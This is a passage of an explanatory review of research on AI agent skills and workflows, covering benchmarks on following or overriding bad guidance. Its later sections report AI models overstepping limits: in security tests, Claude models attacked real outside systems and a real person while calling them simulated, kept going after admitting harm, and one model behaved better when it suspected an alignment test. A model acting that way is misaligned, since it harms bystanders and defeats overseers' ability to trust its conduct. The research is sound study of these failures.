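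Liu, Lin and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem. A model that learns from recorded runs can often predict the next action from the previous ones, with little need to use the task. They trained seven open models, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, on such recordings. They changed the task so that the recorded action was wrong and counted how often the model chose it anyway. The rate rose during training in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. For Llama-3.1-8B in the household environment, it rose from 2.6% to 42.9%.

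Teaching a model to restate the task before each action did not solve the problem. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly repeated that it had to put two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. These were small models trained for the experiment, so the rates may be quite different for commercial agents.

### Harmless procedures and unsafe requests

A skill's author usually assumes that the request is acceptable. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested skills on both harmless and harmful requests. They distilled the skills from successful runs on harmless tasks and gave them to five small models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3-30B. The skills raised success on harmless requests by 10.3 points on average. On harmful requests, they raised the share of runs in which the agent took an unsafe action by the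 same amount. In the paper's opening example, a user asks a household robot to microwave a phone. The agent refuses when it has no skill, but with one it recognises the danger and still microwaves the phone.

To find out which part of a skill mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed either the numbered procedure or the description, but only for Qwen3-30B. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which the model took at least one unsafe action. SafeAgentBench covers household tasks, AgentHarm covers misuse of online tools (such as fraud), and LPS-Bench covers general computer use.

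| What the agent received | SafeAgentBench | AgentHarm | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 71.3% | 22.8% | 53.8% |
| Full skill | 86.7% | 30.7% | 66.2% |
| Skill without its procedure | 67.3% | 16.8% | 58.5% |
| Skill without its description | 78.7% | 35.6% | 64.6% |

Removing the procedure lowered the rate by 19.4, 13.9 and 7.7 points. On the first two benchmarks, this drop was larger than the increase the skill had caused. Removing the description had mixed effects.

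The shorter length of the shortened skills might have made a difference by itself. But when the researchers replaced the skills with unrelated text of equal length, Qwen3-30B took fewer unsafe actions than it did with no skill, so extra length does not explain the increase. The third result is also based on few cases, since LPS-Bench had 65 harmful requests and 7.7 points is five of them.

One of the published skills tells the agent to find an object, slice it, deal with any failure and confirm that both actions succeeded. No step has the agent consider whether it should slice the object, because the skill came from harmless runs where nobody needed to ask. A procedure can carry over an assumption that held for all the tasks it came from, just as a template can carry over a folder.

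As an alternative to rewriting the skill, Zhang and colleagues also had a separate model check each tool call before it ran. With full skills, this cut the rate of unsafe actions by 24 to 46 points but lowered the success rate on harmless requests by 3 to 8 points.

### When specific detail helps

Specific detail can also be what makes a skill useful. The flood skill in SkillsBench worked because it named one statistical distribution and the functions to apply it. The most helpful skill in SWE-Skills-Bench, which produced a gain of 17.7 points, directed agents to a particular library for reading configuration files. All 40 runs with the skill used that library. Without the skill, 20 of 40 did, and many agents wrote their own fragile code instead. A skill that only recommended "a suitable library" would probably have helped less.

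The library and the misplaced folder are equally specific, but the library was right for all ten tasks and the folder was wrong for at least three. A detail's specificity matters less than whether it holds for every task the skill will be used for. A benchmark can make such details look easier to choose than they are. In SWE-Skills-Bench, a model wrote each skill's ten tasks from the skill's text, so the tasks suited the library named there. A company that uses a different library would get no benefit from the same skill, and might get code it has to replace.

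A detail in a skill can suit one group of users and not another. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) refined versions of a skill for handling PDF files, each using runs from a single job role. The project managers' version improved results on their tasks by 11.7 points, and the data scientists' version improved results on theirs by 6.2. When the researchers swapped the two versions, results fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly needed summaries for executives, while data scientists needed to extract data, and each version specified details that suited its own role but not the other.

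Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, found a similar pattern when agents wrote skills from their own past work. Across 11 models and three sets of office, data and app tasks, skills drawn from a whole task lowered average success by 1.2 points when written as text and 4.1 when written as code. Skills drawn from a single subtask raised it by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 as code. The effect could be much larger for a strong model. On tasks involving several apps, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.1% without skills and 58.0% with text skills from whole tasks. When it worked by subtasks, it scored 68.3% without skills and 72.4% with subtask skills. A whole task includes the particular combination of steps that one user wanted, while a subtask such as finding a contact's address recurs in many tasks.

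Feng and colleagues also measured how closely each skill matched real tasks and how evenly its relevance was spread across them. Neither measure predicted success alone, but their product did. A skill for entering one supplier's March invoices matches a few tasks very closely but is useless for the rest, while "Check your work carefully" applies equally to every task but matches none closely. A procedure for entering any supplier's invoice does reasonably well on both measures. This finding is a correlation, but it counts against simply making skills vaguer. SWE-Skills-Bench does, however, recommend abstract guidance over templates with fixed paths and values.

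An author can also keep the detail and state how far it applies. Based on their comparisons of published skills, Cheng and colleagues recommend marking which values in an example the agent should replace and which structure it should keep, and explaining which conditions justify each method. The template for automation files would have addressed the mistake directly if it had included a note that the folder is only an example and that the task's own path takes precedence. Cheng and colleagues have not tested each recommendation separately, so we don't know how reliably agents would follow such a note.

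## Following good guidance and overriding bad guidance

Selective reliance means using guidance where it helps and overriding it where it is wrong. GPT-5.5 did this when it dropped the slow method that the exam-scheduling skills recommended. An agent that is allowed to depart from advice must still notice when the advice is wrong and then override it.

Selective reliance is easy to confuse with ability, obedience or plain distrust. The pass rates below are invented to show the difference.

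| Agent | No guidance | Good guidance | Bad guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Distrustful | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Selective | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Able but obedient | 85% | 95% | 45% |

The last agent is the best at the task itself, but bad guidance lowers its score by 40 points. A useful test needs both good and bad guidance on the same tasks, because the selective agent can't be distinguished from the obedient one when all the guidance is good, or from the distrustful one when it is all bad.

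### The same task with five workflows

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, built such a test in September 2026 and called it Box²-Bench. The model, the task and the checker stay the same, and only the workflow changes:

- **None:** the model gets the task alone.
- **Good:** it also gets eight useful steps.
- **Bad:** it gets eight steps that look sensible but lead to a wrong result.
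- **Partial:** it gets the first four good steps and nothing after them.
- **Mixed:** it gets the first four good steps, followed by the last four bad ones.

Qwen3.5-Plus wrote the workflows, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed them, and every tested model received the same text. The first four steps of a bad workflow are little more than general preparation. The error appears in step 5, and steps 6 to 8 build on it and check the result in a way that doesn't catch it. The reviewer rejected errors that were too obvious, but a careful reader could find each remaining error by comparing the workflow with the task.

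In one published example, the model has to count the ways of rearranging six objects whose order divides 6. The order is the number of times you have to repeat a rearrangement before every object is back in its place. The mixed workflow starts with the correct condition, then silently changes "divides 6" to "equals 6". The order divides 6 for 396 rearrangements but equals 6 for only 240, so a model that follows the later steps will get the wrong total.

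The tests covered mathematics, programming, web search and office automation. None of the three models is among the strongest of December 2026.

| Field and model | None | Good | Bad | Partial | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.7% | 83.3% | 33.3% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.7% | 80.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% | 83.3% | 56.7% |
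| **Programming** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.0% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.7% | 36.7% | 13.3% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| **Web search** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 46.7% | 46.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.0% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
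| **Office automation** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.4% | 80.3% | 65.6% | 84.8% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.3% | 83.0% | 57.3% | 83.6% | 70.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 45.6% | 62.4% | 43.2% | 62.9% | 54.2% |

Most of these scores move in steps of 3.3 points because each field had only 30 tasks. (The office scores don't, so that benchmark evidently gives partial credit.) In the first row, Gemini solved 23 of the 30 problems without a workflow, 25 with the good one, 10 with the bad one, 24 with the partial one and 13 with the mixed one. Wang and colleagues compute four differences from each row. For this one they are:

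- **Use of good guidance** (good − none): 25 − 23 = 2 more problems, or +6.7 points
- **Resistance to bad guidance** (bad − none): 10 − 23 = 13 fewer, or −43.3 points
- **Effect of guidance stopping** (partial − good): 24 − 25 = 1 fewer, or −3.3 points
- **Effect of guidance turning bad** (mixed − partial): 13 − 24 = 11 fewer, or −36.7 points

A difference of one or two problems could easily be chance, but the loss of 13 is much harder to explain that way. Gemini had failed 7 problems without a workflow, so at most 7 could have changed from wrong to right. If all 7 did, 20 must have changed from right to wrong. If the bad workflow had no effect, 27 changes would split at least that unevenly only about 2% of the time, and any other combination with a net loss of 13 would be even less likely.

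Good workflows raised the score in 8 of the 12 rows, but three of those gains came from a single task. The clearest gains were in office automation, at 5.9 to 16.8 points. Bad workflows lowered the score in all 12 rows, by 2.3 to 43.3 points. Two of those losses also came from a single task, so the consistent direction is better evidence than most of the individual figures. The rows are not 12 independent tests, though, because all three models received the same 30 bad workflows in each field.

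The mathematics rows also show that selective reliance differs from ability. Without a workflow, the three models solved 23, 23 and 24 problems. With the bad workflow, Gemini lost 13 of them, GLM lost 12 and DeepSeek lost only 3, a difference that their scores without a workflow would not have predicted.

These losses show how models respond to mistakes designed to be hard to spot. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often people write workflows with such errors, so the losses don't establish how much harm ordinary guidance does.

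### When guidance turns bad halfway through

A model may do worse with the mixed workflow than with the good one because the four bad steps at the end misled it, or because it lacked the good steps they replaced. The partial workflow distinguishes between these explanations because it contains only the mixed workflow's four good steps. A model that recognised and ignored the bad steps would do about as well with the mixed workflow as with the partial one.

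In 10 of the 12 rows, the models did worse with the mixed workflow, so they were still relying on it after it had turned bad. Losing the later good steps hardly mattered, since in 9 rows the models did at least as well with the partial workflow as with the full good one.

Wang and colleagues describe this as inertia, in which useful early steps lead the model to rely on the workflow and it then fails to revise that reliance. The data do not clearly support the claim that good early steps create the reliance. If a good start made models more trusting, bad steps should do more damage after good ones than in a workflow that was bad throughout. In most comparisons they did less. Gemini's loss in mathematics, for example, was 36.7 points after a good start and 43.3 without one. The models may simply have followed each step regardless of how good the earlier ones were.

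A larger test, with 500 tasks in the simulated online shop WebShop, showed almost no persistence. Three Qwen3.5 models lost 5.6 to 11.4 points with a workflow that was bad from the start, but the gap between mixed and partial workflows ranged only from −3.1 to +0.5 points. The early steps may determine which product the agent looks for, so later errors do less harm, but the study did not test this. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American school mathematics competition, the same gap was −14.4 points for Qwen3-4B and −10.0 for Qwen3-8B.

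Larger size did not protect models from bad guidance. On WebShop, the smallest of the three models lost about 27% of its successes when given the bad workflow, and the largest lost about 40%.

### Training a model on bad workflows

Wang and colleagues then tried to teach selective reliance to two open models, Qwen3-4B for mathematics and Qwen3.5-9B for WebShop. They used only bad workflows in training and kept the good ones for the test.

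Fine-tuning first showed the model how to solve mathematics problems despite bad workflows, using 2,555 examples that each combined a problem and a bad workflow with a correct solution. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempted problems with bad workflows and was rewarded only for reaching the right answer, so it was free to find its own way around the bad advice.

The table shows how many of the 30 AIME problems Qwen3-4B solved at each stage. The model answered every problem eight times, and its most common answer counted as its final answer.

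| Version of Qwen3-4B | None | Good | Bad | Benefit of good workflow | Penalty from bad workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 24 | 14 | +13.3 points | −20.0 points |
| Fine-tuned | 22 | 21 | 20 | −3.3 points | −6.7 points |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 22 | 24 | 17 | +6.7 points | −16.7 points |

Fine-tuning cut the penalty from bad workflows from 20.0 points to 6.7, but good workflows no longer helped. Reinforcement learning then restored half of the original benefit from good workflows but reversed 10 of the 13.3 points that fine-tuning had gained on bad ones. After this last stage, the model solved three more problems with good workflows and three fewer with bad ones. It had moved back towards following workflows in general rather than learning when to follow them.

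The final version solved the same number of problems as the original model when given good workflows, and three more when given bad ones. It also solved two more with no workflow, so much of its improvement with bad workflows may come from better mathematical ability. The test had only 30 problems, too few to establish any of these differences.

A model can identify bad guidance and still follow it. On the rearrangement problem, a single example that the researchers chose as an illustration, the original model identified that the mixed workflow contradicted the question but followed the workflow anyway. It solved the problem in 1 of 16 attempts. The fine-tuned version solved it in 8 and the final version in all 16.

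The WebShop results come from many more tasks. Fine-tuning raised the success rate with bad workflows from 15.4% to 30.2%, while the rate with good workflows fell only from 35.6% to 33.6%. The benefit of a good workflow shrank from 10.4 points to 2.8, mostly because the success rate without one rose from 25.2% to 30.8%. Reinforcement learning changed little.

This looks like a better trade-off than the one in mathematics, but it is not clear evidence that the model follows good workflows and overrides bad ones. After fine-tuning, the model scored between 30% and 34% whether it had a good workflow, a bad one or none. A model that had stopped using workflows would get similar scores.

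### What the training objective leaves open

The results could hardly have settled this question, because the training itself does not distinguish a selective model from one that ignores every workflow. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −average of log P(correct solution | problem, bad workflow)

The vertical bar means "given". The loss falls when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution, given the problem and the bad workflow.

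Suppose one model ignores all workflows, and another rejects bad ones but follows good ones. If both assign the correct solution a probability of 0.7 in every training example, both have a loss of −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. The second model might do far better than the first when given a good workflow, but the loss formula never includes one, so training doesn't favour the second model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that any continued use of good workflows has to come from generalisation.

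The same argument applies to their reinforcement learning, which rewarded success only on problems with bad workflows. The benefit of good workflows partly returned on AIME, but the reward cannot have selected for it directly. The partial return may have been a side effect of the training, or chance.

If training included good workflows, a model that ignored them would score lower than one that used them, because it would miss solutions that the workflows make easier to find. Wang and colleagues deliberately left good workflows out to test whether models would still use good guidance without that training.

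They also tested whether the training carried over to other kinds of text. Versions of the WebShop model answered 30 questions about an archive, three times each, after reading a short note that was either right or wrong, and they could search the archive to check the note. With a wrong note, the original model gave 9 correct answers out of 90, the fine-tuned version 13 and the final version 12. Training made the model search somewhat more often, in about 67 of these 90 runs for the final version compared with 59 for the original. Every correct answer came from a run in which the model had searched, but most searches did not lead to a correct answer.

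### When the skill is binding

Box²-Bench treats every workflow as advice, because the score depends only on the result. Sometimes, though, the agent must obey the skill and be selective about everything else it reads. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) studies this case with a benchmark called SourceClash.

In the paper's opening example, a skill requires vegan cooking and the model also receives a classic tiramisu recipe. The recipe has useful information about how the dessert works, but it calls for eggs and mascarpone. The model would lose that information by ignoring the recipe and break the vegan requirement by copying it.

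SourceClash has 1,271 tasks from ten fields, including medicine, finance and law, and each task has five versions. An answer is valid if it includes everything the skill requires and nothing it forbids. The figures are averages over nine models, all now old, from Llama-2-13B to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| What the model received | Valid answers |
|---|---|
| Skill, with text that repeats its rules | 78.2% |
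| Skill, with compatible text that adds information | 72.8% |
| Skill alone | 32.7% |
| Skill, with text that partly conflicts with it | 25.7% |
| Text without the skill | 1.4% |

Jiang, Cao and colleagues stress the gap of about 50 points between supportive and conflicting text, but most of it comes from the improvement with supportive text. Conflicting text lowered performance by only 7 points on average compared with the skill alone.

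The losses were also concentrated in the four smallest open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which lost between 9.5 and 24.8 points when the conflicting text was added. The other five scored within 2.4 points of what they had scored with the skill alone, and two of them did slightly better. The text did these five no clear harm, but a model that could pick out the useful parts should have gained something from them. These five also failed about two thirds or more of the tasks with the skill alone, so their main weakness was applying the skill.

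The researchers examined the internals of four of the open models to find out how the conflicting text affected them. A model's attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier word, and its value vectors determine what information it takes from that word. The researchers reran the conflicting version of each task while replacing one or the other with its counterpart from the supportive version. When they did this across the whole prompt, replacing the value vectors produced 65% to 83% of the improvement from replacing both, while replacing the weights produced only 9% to 15%. The conflicting text therefore apparently caused failures mostly by changing what information the models took from earlier words, and much less by changing which words they drew on.

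### A false premise in the prompt

Guidance given in advance also includes statements of fact, which can be wrong too. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in its security tests. According to the prompts, the Claude models were in a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration error had left internet access open, and the models took harmful actions against real outside systems.

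Anthropic first attributed this to operational failure, because the models kept describing the systems as simulated in their written reasoning. After closer study, it concluded that the reasoning was biased. The clearest evidence comes from Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its steps.

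So the model was able to read the evidence correctly, but something in its context stopped it. The false premise is an obvious possible cause, but the model's own earlier steps were also in the context.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the session with altered evidence. At one point in the session, stronger signs of a real system raised how often the model said the target might be real from about 11% of replays to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model dropped its original plan every time only when it was plainly told that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

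The model's own work also seemed to make it more likely to keep going. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came last in the context, but in only 40% when three more turns of the model's own activity followed.

The premise fits another incident less well. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target, and it went ahead. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised this, the model went ahead much less often.

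These replays have limits. They started partway through a session in which the model had already gone wrong, and Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results. The company was also assessing its own product, though it has given METR, an outside evaluation group, access to investigate independently.

### Saying that the target was real

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so nobody had told it that the internet was out of reach. The model still described a real person it was acting against as a simulated part of the test.

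In October 2026, the institute published a replay of the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from the summary that replaced the session's history when the context was compacted. They removed words that wrongly described people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test, and that the model was on the real internet. A simulator with no internet access answered the model's tool calls.

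The clarifications did not reduce the harmful conduct. Even with all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs. It had understood them, though, because when the researchers stopped it and asked, about four clarifications were enough for it to say, more often than not, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope.

The false premise cannot fully explain the model's behavior. In this replay, the summary no longer contained the premise and the model contradicted it when asked, but the model still carried on as before. Like Qwen3-4B on the rearrangement problem, Mythos 5 could identify what was wrong but did not act on it.

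A direct order had much more effect. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This is obedience rather than selective reliance, since a selective agent would have stopped once it knew the facts. Conduct this serious needs an enforced constraint, because 3 in 25 is still far too many.

Plain statements of fact had different effects in the two replays. Anthropic's single line stopped the original plan, while the institute's 16 clarifications did not. The clarifications may have been easier to overlook because they were part of a summary of earlier work, whereas Anthropic's line appeared in the latest tool result. But the tasks and the model's earlier steps also differed, so the comparison doesn't show why the results differed.

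Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of faulty argument that models gave when asked whether the person was real. All of them supported the convenient conclusion that the person was simulated. The most common was that the person's repository contained a CLAUDE.md file, which supposedly marked it as a planted target, although ordinary developers who use coding agents keep such files too. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewards models for conclusions that let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training and could not test this.

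Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. This result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did.

Claude Opus 5.5 never continued. That may be a real improvement, but the model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that suspected this generally did not attack. The replay can't show what Opus 5.5 would do if it didn't suspect a test.

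## Testing, narrowing and timing guidance

Training a model to override bad workflows has had mixed results, and most users can't retrain their agent, but they can change the guidance. Several groups tried this in 2026, mostly by running the agent many more times to find out which guidance worked.

### Admitting a skill only if it breaks nothing

Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, built a system that starts with no skills and adds them one edit at a time. Its main test was MedAgentBench, where an agent looks up and updates simulated patient records. After each batch of 48 training tasks, the system goes through four steps:

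1. A language model labels each failure by its mechanism, such as a missing date filter, and groups failures with the same label.
2. The model proposes up to four edits, each of which adds, changes or removes a skill.
3. The agent reruns up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which it had passed and half failed. It does this with the current skills and then with each proposed edit.
4. The system applies the best edit that satisfies the acceptance rule, or none.

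Let F be the number of previously failed tasks that now pass, and R the number of previously passed tasks that now fail. F₀ and R₀ are the same counts for the current skills. The rule is

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀

Suppose F₀ is 3 and R₀ is 2. An edit with F = 9 and R = 4 is better by 4 tasks overall, but the system rejects it because R has risen. An edit with F = 6 and R = 2 is better by only 3 tasks, but the system allows it because R has not risen. If the winning edit still breaks any tasks, the model tries to narrow the condition under which the skill applies.

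With this procedure, the open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 40.6% to 88.8% on new tasks of the same types. Four other models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, gained 17.2 to 40.3 points. Results were weaker on a successor benchmark with longer tasks, where GPT-4.1 gained nothing. Moll and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure for gpt-oss-120b:

| How the system chose edits | Tasks passed |
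|---|---|
| No skills | 40.6% |
| One edit proposed at a time and always applied | 40.1% |
| Up to four edits proposed and all applied | 63.5% |
| Up to four edits tested, one applied at random | 67.2% |
| Full procedure without the condition R ≤ R₀ | 81.8% |
| Full procedure | 88.8% |

Moll and colleagues conclude that writing skills without testing them is no better than having no skills. That is true of the second row, but scores in the third row rose 23 points without any testing. The fourth row is better evidence for testing, because that condition included as many test runs as the full procedure, but their results were ignored and the score was 21.6 points lower.

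The limit on regressions is looser than it looks. It compares totals, so an edit can repair one broken task, break another and still be acceptable. Eighteen previously passed tasks are also too few to catch rare damage. If a skill breaks one in twenty of the tasks an agent could already do, the chance that it breaks none of the 18 is

0.95¹⁸ ≈ 40%

Catching this skill 95% of the time would take about 60 such tasks. The existing test already adds about 411 model calls to a batch that otherwise needs about 120.

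A small test can also make a harmless skill look harmful. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) reanalysed SkillsBench, using some runs to select cases and a held-out run to check them. In one group of apparently harmful cases, the loss shrank from 55.6 points to 6.9 on the held-out run. A team should therefore repeat a comparison in which a skill appears harmful before deleting the skill.

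### Hiding a skill from the tasks it hurts

Some skills help with one kind of task and harm another. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, built a system called ASSAY that keeps such skills but hides them from particular tasks. To estimate what each skill does, the agent attempts 15 development tasks with 12 random selections of skills, or 180 runs in all. Each selection includes any given skill with a probability of 40%. For each skill and task,

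effect = pass rate with the skill − pass rate without it

Suppose a skill is in 5 of the 12 selections. If the agent passes the task with 2 of those 5 and with 5 of the other 7, the estimated effect is 0.40 − 0.71 = −0.31. The other skills are equally likely to appear in either group, so their effects cancel on average.

For a new task, ASSAY finds the eight development tasks with the most similar instructions and averages the skill's effects on them, giving closer matches more weight. If this weighted average is below −0.10, the agent doesn't see the skill.

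On 417 difficult tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated consumer apps, GPT-5.1 passed 52.5% without skills and 49.9% with a full library of skills from its own past work. With ASSAY it passed 66.4%, but hiding skills accounts for only part of this gain because ASSAY also rewrites some skills and adds five hand-written templates. On 168 easier tasks, where the researchers added one component at a time, hiding skills raised the pass rate from 69.9% to 77.4%, or about 13 tasks. Hiding the skills with the best estimates instead lowered performance by 4.7 points, so a shorter prompt doesn't explain the improvement. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, five of the seven models improved.

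The estimates for individual skills are very noisy. Wang and colleagues report that for over 90% of GPT-5.1's skills, the effect varied by more than 0.40 between tasks, and they infer that nearly every skill helps on some tasks and hurts on others. But their simulation shows that with 12 selections, almost any skill would vary this much by chance. The higher pass rates are much better evidence that the method works.

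### When only the description is in context

Tank and Nama object that GRASP and ASSAY do not measure how a description affects an agent that never opens the skill. Both systems partly cover this, because they put the full text of each active skill in the prompt, and a skill that did harm merely by being present would have lost points in the tests.

Neither GRASP nor ASSAY tested the usual arrangement, in which an agent reads a skill's description before loading its body. A skill might pass GRASP's test because its body explains when to use revised figures, then mislead an agent that has read only the word "revised" in the description. Similarly, if a harness using ASSAY hides only the body of a harmful skill, the description could still mislead the agent. Both methods would need to run in the harness that people will use, and ASSAY would have to hide descriptions too.

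### Rewriting a skill after watching it fail

In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested skills in the usual arrangement and let an agent rewrite both the body and the description. The agent runs the current skill on training tasks, traces a failure to a particular action, and writes one or two new versions. For each version, it predicts the effect and states what result would prove the prediction wrong. It scores the versions, sends each to a reviewer that has not seen the agent's reasoning, and then chooses which to keep. It can write at most four versions of each skill. The agent's instructions for this work are themselves a skill, which it had already improved by the same method.

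In one task, the agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene. All 60 individual parts were correct, but a file that combined several of them was not. The rewriting agent found that the export had ignored each group's position in the scene, and it added a script to correct this. The original skill had failed every test run, and the new one passed all five.

The table shows the results for GPT-6 Luna in Codex on 83 SkillsBench tasks.

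| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent just before the task | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Skill∞, with its original instructions | 55.9% |
| Skill∞, with its improved instructions | 60.7% |

Skill∞'s lead over human-written skills came from only some fields. It scored 92% on the five mathematics tasks, compared with 40% for the human-written skills, but did worse in natural science (57.1% against 67.1%), cybersecurity and finance. A failed check can show that coordinates are wrong, but may not show which method a specialist would have used. Optimising each skill took about 8.7 million input tokens, most of them cached, so it makes sense only for recurring work.

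Huang's machine-written data-science skills brought no reliable gain. Huang also tested their parts separately, in case a helpful part was offsetting a harmful one. The pass rate was 68.3% without a skill, 67.5% with the procedure alone, 68.5% with the procedure and worked examples, and 67.3% with the procedure and reference notes. It was 66.9% with an irrelevant skill about office supplies that was as long as the full version.

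The model that wrote Huang's skills could research the subject but never saw another model use them, so it could not learn that its general advice on missing values would override a request for the median. Tao and colleagues gave their agent records of each run, the checker's results, and the tests and reference solutions for the training tasks, which is far more than most skill writers have. The more closely those training tasks resemble the final test, the weaker the 60.7% is as evidence about unfamiliar work.

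Huang and Skill∞ also differed in ways other than feedback. Huang used one skill for every 14 tasks, while Skill∞ optimised one for each SkillsBench task. Huang's models had no tools, and they already passed half of the tasks more than 80% of the time. The GRASP experiment in which test results were ignored is clearer evidence that feedback matters, because the rest of the procedure stayed the same.

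### Advice written for one task

A skill has to suit every task it might be used for. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (HSAD; Koyluoglu, 2026) instead trains a small model to write separate advice for each task just before the agent starts, leaving the agent unchanged.

To create the training data, a strong model first describes the agent's past failures, and the researcher groups these notes into a fixed list of directives. The agent then attempts each training question under several general strategies. Another model uses the graded results to select the strategy and directives that would have helped. The small advisor learns to make the same selection from the question alone. The advice explicitly allows the agent to fall back on its own exploration.

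The main test used 220 questions written by experts and a financial research agent from Samaya, where Koyluoglu works. Advice raised the share of grading criteria that the agent met from 52.9% to 56.6%, and the cost per question from $0.93 to $1.14. At high effort, the same agent met 56.0% for $1.81 per question. These costs exclude the training data, which required four runs on each of 1,819 questions at about a dollar a run, or roughly $7,000.

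This gain is relative to no advice, not to a fixed text with the same directives. Results on the shopping benchmark WebShop come closer to that comparison. A general directive to click every required option did not help Qwen3-4B. Naming the option the user requested, for example by telling the agent to click the size button labelled "x-large", raised its score by 8.9 points on validation tasks. In the final test, the full advice raised the share of perfect purchases from 3.8% to 23.2%, while the named options alone raised it to 19.4%. A simple text-matching rule can extract those options, so most of this gain didn't require a trained advisor.

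### Advice during the work

HSAD gives all its advice before the agent has opened a file or seen an error. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) uses a cheaper model to do the work and a trained controller, ARIA, to decide when to consult a stronger one. ARIA decides before each new instruction to the cheaper model, when progress stalls, and just before the final answer.

ARIA's controller is a small table, not a language model. The table covers 24 situations, defined by how far the work has progressed, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether the agent has already received advice. ARIA learns from training runs whether consulting in each situation raises the chance of success enough to justify a fixed penalty. It can consult up to four times per task.

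Gemini 3 Flash did the work and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the advice. The table shows the pass rate and the cost of running each test set of 40 or 50 tasks.

| When the agent received advice | Programming | Terminal work | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| Once, at the start | 24.0%, $10.90 | 24.0%, $11.34 | 70.0%, $5.69 |
| At random moments | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
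| At the start and end, and when stuck | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
| When ARIA chose | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
| Stronger model did all the work | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

On programming tasks, ARIA's pass rate was twice that of giving advice only at the start, at about twice the cost. Some of that gain came from giving more advice, since ARIA consulted 2.8 times per task. Timing clearly mattered too, because random timing used 2.5 consultations per task and scored 20 points lower than ARIA. ARIA's lead over the simple rule in the fourth row is less certain. It amounts to three or four of the 50 programming tasks, and there was no lead on terminal work.

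More than half of ARIA's programming consultations came just before the agent submitted its answer, when there was finished work to check. But good timing does not stop an agent from using advice selectively. In 58% of ARIA's remaining programming failures, the main problem was that the agent had ignored input such as this advice. Human reviewers checked a sample of these cases for Sowietzki and colleagues and confirmed that the advice was relevant and had reached the agent.

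### Rewriting an over-prescriptive skill

Most teams have no trained advisor, but they can edit a skill. Here is an invented one for the bookkeeping agent:

```
---
name: payment-matching
description: Use for all work with payments, invoices or ledgers.
---
1. You MUST match payments to invoices with scripts/solve.py,
   which searches for the best overall combination.
2. You MUST save the result as exports/matches.csv.
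3. You MUST run the full ledger check after every change.
4. You MUST NOT change a closed month.
```

And here is a version that leaves more to the task:

```
---
name: payment-matching
description: Matches bank payments to open customer invoices. Use when
  the user asks which payments settle which invoices. Not for
  supplier invoices.
---
TAKE FROM THE REQUEST
- The period, the output path and the file format.
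```

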